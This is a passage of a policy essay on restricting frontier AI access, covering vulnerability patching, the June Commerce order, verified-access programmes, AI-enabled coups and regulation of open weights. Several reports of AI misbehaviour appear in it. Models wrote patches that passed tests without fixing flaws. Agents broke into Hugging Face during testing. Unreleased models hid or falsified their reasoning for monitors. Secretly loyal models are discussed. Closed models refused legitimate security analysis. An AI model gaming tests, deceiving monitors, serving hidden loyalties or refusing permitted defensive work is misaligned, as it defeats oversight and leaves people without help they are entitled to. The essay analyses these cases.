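There are too few people to check and fix the flaws. In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. In October Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic also offered maintainers a scanner whose results they could sort through themselves, which moves some of the checking onto them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer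 tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault, Stenberg had analysed 34 of them by early November and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

AI can't yet simply take over the repairs either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, often closing only some of the routes an attacker could take or adding code that passed the tests without fixing the cause of the flaw. The six flaws were unusually hard, so the models may do better on ordinary ones.

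Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster than volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so those repairs didn't require restricting Mythos Preview.

The head start ended, at least in part, in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is comparable to Mythos Preview on some hacking tests. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months earlier. On 8 September, VulnCheck counted 202 ledger entries marked as fixed. The head start had therefore produced at least a few hundred known repairs in open-source software by the time anyone could download a comparable model. It probably produced many more in the partners' own products, but outsiders cannot count those.

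Because repairs were slow, the delay achieved less than the headline number of flaws suggests, but a longer delay would have achieved more. Garrity is more sceptical. He found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, so he doubts that the rest were of much use to them. He may be right about many of them, but we would also expect little exploitation if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

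### The June order and GLM-5.2

Anthropic had chosen whom to admit to Project Glasswing, but the Commerce Department overrode those choices on 12 June with an order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order covered foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic said in a statement that day that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said defenders did such work every day. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns about the safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

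The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the approved users more than the safeguards. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

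By then, people who had lost access could use GLM-5.2, a new Chinese model. Sources give different release dates because Z.ai released it in two stages. Paying subscribers got it on 13 June, according to Willison, and the weights followed on 16 June, a date CAISI also gives. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a developer can hardly prepare such a release in a day. GLM-5.2 was a serious alternative for ordinary programming, but it was much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, so it didn't replace everything the order had taken away.

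The order may have made Fable 5 somewhat safer, because it led to the new classifier and to Anthropic's promises of cooperation. It isn't clear how much of this required taking the models away from every customer. Axios noted in late June that nobody had explained exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

The costs are easier to identify. Customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks without notice, and Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), a security researcher said he studied frontier models to learn what AI would soon be able to do in hacking and persuasion. He worried that restricting access would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate those abilities.

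### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks from 14 August. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and worked on testing and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

The delay applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available at launch through Z.ai's subscriptions and API. Most of the new safeguards protected only Z.ai's own service, and the company acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

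Two weeks is also very little time for repairs. According to Anthropic, maintainers need about two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical, in software including the Linux kernel. A security partner could fix a few urgent problems in two weeks, but maintainers could hardly work through that many flaws.

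Almost nobody lost anything because of the delay. Z.ai also reasonably objected to longer restrictions, arguing that developers of open-source software and small security teams need advanced defensive tools too, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control those tools. Maintainers could ask Z.ai to scan their code with a GLM model, much as Anthropic would offer to do with Claude in October. A free scan gives maintainers some of the benefit of a powerful model without giving attackers the weights, so Z.ai's own programme shows that helping small teams doesn't always require an open release.

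### Defenders whom the safeguards turned away

Restrictions can also hurt defenders who have access to a closed model, because its safeguards may block legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to use closed frontier models to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards blocked the analysis. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' systems couldn't tell whether the sender was investigating an attack or preparing one.

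Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct what had happened, identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours and would usually have taken days. It also didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone. A closed provider might have kept that data, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5 to study attempts to get around the safeguards.

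Hugging Face supports open weights and so benefits from telling this story, but the story is credible because an automated filter that looks for attack code will find it in the records of an attack. The breach also shows that safeguards can affect attackers and defenders unevenly. OpenAI had switched them off for the agents that broke in, while the company cleaning up afterwards was using models with safeguards on.

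Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, had a similar experience with less at stake. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent his team had just released. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks and then refused to go further, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, tried to switch from Fable 5 to a less capable model. Ng's team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He adds that several security officers have told him such refusals frustrate them.

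Refusing to help people find problems in their own code has a security benefit, though Ng writes that he can't think of one. A model can't easily verify whose code it is, and because OpenWorker's code is public, an attacker could send the same files with the same request. Ng's request also closely resembles the one that got Fable 5 taken offline in June, when the government objected that a user could get the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. If governments punish developers for answering such requests, developers will block more of them, including requests from people like Ng.

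He concludes that open models lead to more secure software. His experience shows that they helped his team, but attackers can use GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the same way, and he doesn't compare how much attackers gain with how much his team did.

### Verified access

The developers' main answer to these complaints is to check who the user is and relax the safeguards for people who pass. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose legitimate work its new safeguards would affect, and the programme was running by late May. In June Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, though it mentioned this mainly as evidence of how strong they were.

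On 6 October Anthropic expanded the programme to three levels of access. Qualifying professionals can now apply to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks, and existing Glasswing members will move to a level called Specialized Access. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and in June it made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive. Mierczuk and colleagues, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, used both programmes for their patching study, so the programmes aren't open only to the largest technology firms.

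Verification could solve Ng's problem, since his team had time to apply and could have shown that the project was theirs. It works less well in an emergency. Anthropic's programme already existed when the agents broke into Hugging Face, but a company that has never applied has no time to wait for approval while it is under attack. Enrolling likely victims in advance would help, though any organisation with a computer network is a possible victim. Verification also doesn't remove the need to send confidential records to another company. To avoid sending them, a defender needs a model it can run on its own machines, and the capable ones are currently open-weight models, which attackers can also download.

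## How does restricted access concentrate power?

Anyone who uses a closed model, with or without verification, depends on the developer's decision to keep serving them. Critics say that too many such decisions now rest with a few companies. They object that a developer may exploit dependent customers, choose who gets a new ability first, keep its best models for itself, or shape what lawmakers regard as dangerous. A government may also find a technology easier to control when only a few companies supply it. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

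### An early warning

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave an early and sweeping version of the critique in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had just proposed official standards and possibly licences for frontier models.

He starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. If regulators insist on safe models anyway, the public can have only a narrow service, such as a chat window, while the developer's staff keep the full model. The full model is far more useful because its holders can retrain it, study it, run it without filters and use it to build a better one.

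When access to frontier models is restricted, people who want money or power will try to get hold of them. Rich companies and governments can train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. Others can steal the weights, bribe or blackmail someone who has them, or seek senior jobs at the AI companies or the government departments that regulate them. Howard expects the strongest models to end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous, and well-meaning organisations to end up run by experts at chasing profits. He would rather regulate dangerous uses, make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the infrastructure itself.

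Howard wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This step in his argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any release. He could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then a rule about use would also have to cover much of development.

He also argues both that control is futile, because weights are easy to copy and volunteers could train models together on gaming computers, and that it would create an overwhelming monopoly. These claims are in tension, because the monopoly wouldn't last if volunteers could keep up. Three years later, frontier models still come from companies with very large data centres, so his fear of monopoly looks better founded than his claim that control is futile.

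### Customers with few suppliers

A business that builds on a hosted model adapts its software, tests and working habits to that model. Switching means repeating much of this work, so the developer can raise prices or change its terms and still keep many customers. If the few alternatives have similar terms, customers also gain little by switching.

The usual evidence for this market power is that three providers handle about 88% of US enterprises' API use. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) attributes this figure to Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote *Open-weight AI*, leads AI governance at Reflection, an open-weight developer that signed the July letter.

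Menlo's estimate comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025, all at companies already using AI. Respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and checked them against published financial figures. The result is an estimate of spending that excludes consumers and other countries. It was ten months old when Kostanyan used it.

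Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had put the same three companies at 77% only a few months earlier. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, ranks them in a completely different order:

| Provider | Menlo, 2023 | Menlo, mid-2025 | Menlo, November 2025 | Langfuse, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% | 55.3% |
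| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% | 13.1% |
| All three | 69% | 77% | 88% | 75.7% |

The two sources even disagree about the trend. In Menlo's data, the three companies' joint share rose by 19 points in about two years, while in Langfuse's it fell from 90% to 76% in the year to September 2025. Each source covers a particular group of users, not the whole market.

Both sets of figures still show a concentrated market. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Menlo's November shares give at least 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, and Langfuse's give at least 3,280.

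Customers have nevertheless been willing to switch suppliers. Menlo estimates that OpenAI lost nearly half its market share in two years, mostly to Anthropic and Google, so no supplier could assume its customers would stay.

The 88% also doesn't show that restricted access caused the concentration. Businesses could download open-weight models throughout 2025, yet their share of enterprise use fell from 19% to 11%, partly because Meta's Llama had stopped improving. Most businesses chose closed models because they preferred them. Restriction matters more after a business has chosen a closed model, because it can't keep a copy of the model it relies on. In June, for example, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

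### Choosing who goes first

A developer that gives a powerful model only to selected users lets them act before everyone else. They can repair their products, find a promising drug or automate their work while competitors wait. Organisations that hope to get access next have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and perhaps to avoid criticising it publicly, even if the developer never asks them to.

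Project Glasswing, whose first members were mostly large companies, is the best example of the first part of this argument. But choosing those companies made sense for security, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its friends or that a partner kept quiet to protect its place. The claim that partners keep quiet is plausible, but so far it is only inferred from their incentives.

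This power grows with the range of things a model can do. Restricting a hacking tool mostly affects computer security, but a company that restricts a model able to do original research can influence which problems get solved. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Everyone can read the proof, but a mathematician elsewhere couldn't buy access to the same tool to work on a different problem. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some people want this to become general practice, with the strongest models kept inside the companies and outsiders benefiting through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

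### Models that nobody outside may use

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had proved hard, perhaps impossible, to control. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

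Mills's sources are anonymous, and they describe a debate rather than a decision. Many of them also worry that executives will put profit ahead of safety and release too much. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

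Delaying a model's release gives the developer an advantage that lasts about as long as the delay, although at first it looks the same as withholding the model permanently. Once the model is released, customers can use it, outsiders can check what the developer said about it, and rivals can learn from its outputs. If the model is never released, the developer can keep using it to write software, plan strategy and design its successor, and nobody outside can see how good the model is. A law that requires tests only before release would never apply to such a model, which is one reason Amodei's November outline also covers training and internal use.

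As a simple model, suppose that capability doubles every *d* months. A developer that always releases its models *L* months late stays 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> times ahead of the public. If it stops releasing models and nobody else catches up, its lead keeps growing, reaching a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> after *t* months.

| Policy | Lead if capability doubles every 6 months | Lead if it doubles every 2 months |
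|---|---|---|
| Every release six months late | 2 times | 8 times |
| No releases for one year | 4 times | 64 times |
| No releases for two years | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Capability has no agreed unit, so only the pattern matters here. The table also shows that a fixed delay gives a larger lead as progress speeds up, even if the developer's policy doesn't change.

Other developers can stop the lead from growing like this by releasing comparable models. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, but testers measured that lag against closed models they could use. The lag behind the companies' internal models must be larger, and nobody outside the companies can measure it. Restricting access to a model also stops other developers from distilling it, because they can't query it.

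In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects the leading companies to drift towards private use even if they never decide on it for safety reasons. He points out that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company improve its next one. The company has to build classifiers and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for jobs such as designing presentations. Releases may also become unpopular as AI replaces more workers. Selling today's models will also seem less important to a company that expects to earn far more by being first to reach superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability).

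Patel therefore wants to amend Amodei's proposed waiting period. Under his version, a company would have to give the public access to a new model for at least 90 days before using that model to build its successor. The public version could have safeguards, and could even refuse to do AI research. His main argument is that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to design the next generation of AI.

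That is convincing if the danger is the model's own behaviour, since a deceptive model could corrupt its successor, but less so if the danger is the user. An obedient model might help a stranger make a weapon and still be fairly safe with a company's own vetted researchers. Patel's rule would then make the company wait until its public safeguards were good enough, and he would probably welcome the delay. The rule would also leave some of the inequality Howard described, because employees could use the model without the filters that the public gets.

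### AI-enabled coups

The catastrophic version of the critique is that a small group could take over a country using AI that nobody else has. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. The paper argues that AI able to do the work of these soldiers and officials would remove the need for human cooperation, even in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

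The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state or a general could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Each replacement might look like ordinary cost-cutting, but by the end few people would be left who could refuse an unlawful order.

Secret loyalty, the second factor, could come from inside an AI company. A senior figure could train models to behave normally in every test but secretly serve that person's interests. The armed forces might then put these models in charge of military robots, which would later turn on the government. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, secretly loyal models could also train the same loyalty into the next generation, with few humans in a position to notice.

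The third factor is exclusive access to abilities that would help in a coup, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. A few executives or officials could have a huge number of AI copies do this work at the same time. They wouldn't need to recruit human experts, who might object or tell someone.

Permanent internal use would directly create the third condition. It would also make the second harder to rule out, because outsiders can't audit a model without access to it. Openly loyal AI depends less on who can download a model than on whose orders the state's own systems follow.

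Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to set and enforce rules against helping with a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. They recommend that governments set clear principles for official use of AI and oversee frontier projects more closely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one company's models wouldn't give anyone control of the whole army.

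The recommendations don't require open weights, which would undermine one of the safeguards, since anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusal to help with a coup. But they are also in some tension with the steward argument, because a single, very secure project might be best at keeping weights away from terrorists but would also give its leaders the most exclusive access.

The scenario rests on reasoning about AI that can replace soldiers and officials, not on any past case, so nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Some of its conditions are easier to check. If Mills's sources are right, the leading companies already have much stronger models than the public does. Secret loyalties are also likely to be hard to detect. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal severe hidden misalignment, and a model with a secret loyalty would also hide it during tests.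 Competition provides some protection for now because a plotter at one company would face rivals with similar systems, but that protection would weaken if one company's private lead became very large.

### What Amodei concedes

Amodei accepts much of this. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists, in order, those he most fears could use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He calls it "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company". The companies control data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases have tens or hundreds of millions of daily users. He thinks they could use their products to "brainwash" those users.

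He ranks companies below states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would need to do is illegal or would look very suspicious. This argument is reasonable for armies and police but weaker for persuasion, which he names as the danger, because a company can change what its chatbot tells people without a police force.

In February, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was concentrating in the industry, and that it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that he also saw "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading the companies. If chance decided who leads these companies, the leaders' positions are poor evidence that they deserve them.

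Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance is enough, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. This has become more relevant to his own company, whose shares now trade on the stock market, as Parekh notes. In his January essay, Amodei suggests that AI companies might publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda. The promise about computing power would help guard against the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear, if outsiders could check that companies were keeping it.

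### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

When outsiders can't use a model, most of the evidence about its dangers comes from its developer. Journalists and lawmakers then discuss the dangers the developer looked for, often in the developer's terms, which can become the categories in a law. Kostanyan complains that closed developers design the tests, "grade their own work" and publish the results. Amodei made a similar point in September about Anthropic's long risk reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

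Concentration of power is easy to leave out of a list of AI risks. Chatham House, a British think tank, observed that Google DeepMind's classification of AI risks mentions it only indirectly. A developer that used its own model to gain power could pass all four tests in Anthropic's June framework. It could also gain enormous political influence without causing a catastrophe as the Frontier Act defines one, because the definition counts only casualties and property damage.

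One innocent explanation is that no benchmark can determine whether a model concentrates power, because that depends on who uses it and for what, whereas a tester can measure whether a model writes working exploits. If a law required it, the evaluators that Amodei wants to embed in each company could still check who inside the company may use its models without safeguards, how much computing power those people get, and whether anyone reviews the records.

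Government testers and independent groups already reduce the companies' control over the evidence, but they usually need the developer's cooperation to test closed models. METR's October review depended on Anthropic's cooperation, whereas CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai.

### Few companies are easier for a government to control

A government can pressure three companies far more easily than thousands of people with their own copies of a model. Frontier developers also depend heavily on the state. In an essay about the US government's supply chain restriction on Anthropic, Patel points out that federal officials control the permits for the new power generation that data centres need, and that a president has many other ways to make life difficult for a company that resists. The June order, and OpenAI's agreement soon afterwards to limit GPT-5.6, showed how quickly such pressure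 can work.

Officials justified the June order on security grounds, and neither case shows a government using AI companies for repression. But a government could use the same pressure for other purposes, such as favouring loyal firms or carrying out surveillance. Amodei warns that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government might get round the safeguards that normally protect its citizens. Patel thinks that once mass surveillance is technically possible, the main protection left is the public's expectation that its government won't do it. He praises Anthropic for helping to establish that norm.

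A company that restricts access to its model can refuse to let a government use it. If the model's weights are open, the government can download it and run it on its own machines without asking. Open weights make it harder for a state to cut other people off from AI, but they also remove an obstacle to the state's own misuse of it.

### Do open weights spread the power?

Open weights are a good way for an ordinary business to reduce its dependence on AI suppliers. It can keep running its copy if a supplier raises prices or withdraws a model, and that option should restrain closed developers even if few customers take it. Researchers can also study and retrain the model without permission. Kostanyan adds that relying on a few closed models makes the whole economy fragile, and compares this to the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in 2024.

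Open weights do much less to counter the power companies get from their private models. An open model that is several months old may be a good enough fallback for a hospital's paperwork, but it offers little protection against a company with a much stronger model that nobody else has seen.

Using the weights also requires computing power, which is scarce. Lambert (2026) reports in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that even start-ups that specialise in running models for others are struggling to get enough chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity. Hosts of open-weight models therefore compete little on price. Lambert supports open models but concludes that in these conditions closed developers will win, because they operate on a larger scale and can design their models, data centres and chips to work together. A small organisation with its own copy of a frontier-sized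 model still depends on others if it has to rent the machines to run it.

New open-weight models also depend on large organisations, which have their own reasons for publishing them. Lambert explains that Nvidia supports open models because it doesn't want power to concentrate in a few customers, who would design their own chips and reduce its profits. Nvidia therefore benefits commercially from having many buyers of AI chips, but not from having many competitors selling them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had championed open models, resigned in November, and Lambert expects much of the company's funding for these models to end. Copies already downloaded will keep working, but they will fall behind if nobody publishes better ones.

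Money alone may not replace that support. Lambert agrees with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that talent is the harder problem, because most of the best researchers already work at a few large companies. Lambert considers Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, the best Western open-weight model in some time, but it remains far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For now, an American business that uses the strongest open-weight model to avoid depending on Anthropic or OpenAI will probably depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

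Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, doubts that either side in the July dispute wants to change who holds power. Scott reads the open-weights letter as a plan to build customisable AI more deeply into the economy and public life. *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from frontier companies' employees, could make those few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Scott argues that the two letters together lead to a two-tier arrangement in which AI is everywhere but a small group manages the most advanced systems.

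Scott fairly describes what would happen if the companies published their weaker models and kept the strongest for themselves, as OpenAI already does with some of its models. Scott is less persuasive about *Pacing the Frontier*, because a slowdown that bound every leading company could also shrink their private lead. The effect would depend on whether people outside the companies set and enforced the limits.

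Lambert worries more about a careless law against open models. He thinks it would be easy to pass after one serious attack, and that the resulting concentration of power would be far harder to undo. His warning resembles the closed developers' argument that nobody can recall published weights. Lawmakers could repeal a ban, but by then researchers and customers might have moved to closed companies.

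## Can a safety rule shut out competitors?

A law can keep open-weight models off the market without banning them or naming any company. It could impose costs that only large companies can easily pay, or make developers liable for what strangers do with their models. It could also require things that only a hosted service can do, or forbid training methods that smaller developers rely on.

### Raising rivals' costs

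Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways for a dominant firm to weaken its competitors. It can sell below cost, losing money now in the hope of earning it back after rivals leave. Or it can raise its rivals' costs, which can be profitable immediately, even if every rival survives, because firms with higher costs produce less. One example in the paper is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

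A rule can benefit the dominant firm even if it raises that firm's costs too. In their model, one large firm sets the price and many small rivals follow it. The large firm gains if the rule raises the price by more than its own average cost. Suppose the rule adds *c* to what it costs a rival to supply one more unit. If the large firm keeps its output unchanged, the model implies that

price rise = *c* ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ (*f* × (1 − *s*)))

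where *s* is the large firm's market share, *e* measures how strongly customers respond to price, and *f* measures how strongly rivals' supply does. With a share of 60%, *e* = 0.5 and *f* = 1, the price rises by 44% of *c*. A rule that cost rivals $1 per unit would then benefit the large firm as long as it cost that firm less than 44 cents per unit. If customers readily go without the product when its price rises, *e* is large and the gain mostly disappears. A company can therefore profit from a rule that binds it as well as its rivals.

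AI fits this model imperfectly. A safety report costs about the same to write whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million, so it mainly adds to fixed costs. Higher fixed costs don't change the cost of serving one more customer, but they can drive a small firm out of the market or discourage it from entering. Hviid and Olczak extended the theory to such costs in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*.

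### Compliance costs and exemptions

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety law costs every frontier developer $5 million a year in tests, audits and legal work.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | Nothing |

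Without an exemption, the cost would be negligible for the largest developer but would take a tenth of the smallest developer's revenue. With the exemption, the law slightly raises the leaders' costs but not those of their small rivals, which is the opposite of what Salop and Scheffman feared. The cost is then highest, relative to revenue, for a company that has just reached the threshold.

Lawmakers have set the threshold in several ways:

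| Rule | Status | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million, and costly retrained versions of them |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Some duties for all frontier developers, more for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Frontier Act, "large" developers | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over 36 months |
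| Frontier Act, "very large" developers | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, both over 36 months |

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* based its threshold on the cost of the model, regardless of company size. It would have covered a start-up that spent $101 million on one very large training run, but not a large company that trained only small models. Its supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have had few or no new duties.

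SB 53 grew out of a working group that California's governor convened after vetoing SB 1047 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies were large enough, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so neither the duties nor the penalties cost the richest developers much.

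An early draft of the federal bill, in June, also used a $500 million threshold, according to ArcaMax. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the two tiers in the version introduced in July, which are shown in the table. The lower revenue threshold is easy to reach, because $50 million over three years is only about $17 million a year. For a company that barely met both lower thresholds, the illustrative $5 million cost would equal 30% of its revenue but only 1.5% of its AI spending. Comparing the cost with revenue therefore makes the burden on a start-up funded by investors look much heavier than it is. The bill also reserves its most demanding duty, continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, for very large developers. Regulators could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

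These exemptions protect small developers better than they protect small users. Few start-ups or hospitals train a frontier model. Most download one from a company rich enough to train it, and that company may be well above the threshold. If a rule discouraged Meta or Nvidia from publishing weights, a start-up that builds on those weights would lose its supplier even if it was exempt itself.

Fixed costs also grow with the number of laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for frontier developers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent audits as the main feature that distinguishes the Illinois bill. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill, and only the version Anthropic endorsed required independent testing every six months. The Frontier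 Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. That would spare developers some duplicate work, but states could no longer go further than Congress in those areas.

### Responsibility for copies

A law that makes developers liable for later misuse is much harder on those who publish weights, because they can't monitor or ban users.

SB 1047's effect on open-weight developers depended on its details. Someone who retrained a covered model with less than $10 million of computing didn't count as a developer and had no duties under the bill. Nearly all retraining costs less than that, so the duty to guard against harm from altered copies stayed mostly with the original developer. But the bill counted only harm that the developer's own actions had caused or materially enabled, which would have let a judge ask whether the attacker could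 have done the same without the model. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, and without that limit no open-weight developer could have complied.

Outside such statutes, it is unclear whether a developer is negligent if someone uses its published weights in a large attack. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds no precedent on the question. This uncertainty alone could discourage publication, because a company that earns nothing from a download has little to offset the risk of an enormous claim.

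In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty to test models carefully before release would leave room for open weights, but a duty to prevent misuse after release might not. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

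The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves more room for open release. It requires large developers to protect only "nonpublic" weights and lists publishing weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment, which clearly implies that some developers will publish. Its emergency powers fit open models less well. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. An open-weight developer could take down only its own download page, so a fair order could require no more than that. The bill gives developers some protection, since a provisional order expires after 45 days and the Secretary must justify it if the developer requests a hearing.

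### Distillation

Restrictions on distillation could also exclude competitors if lawmakers write them too broadly. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Masnick doubted that Moonshot could have done it, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly.

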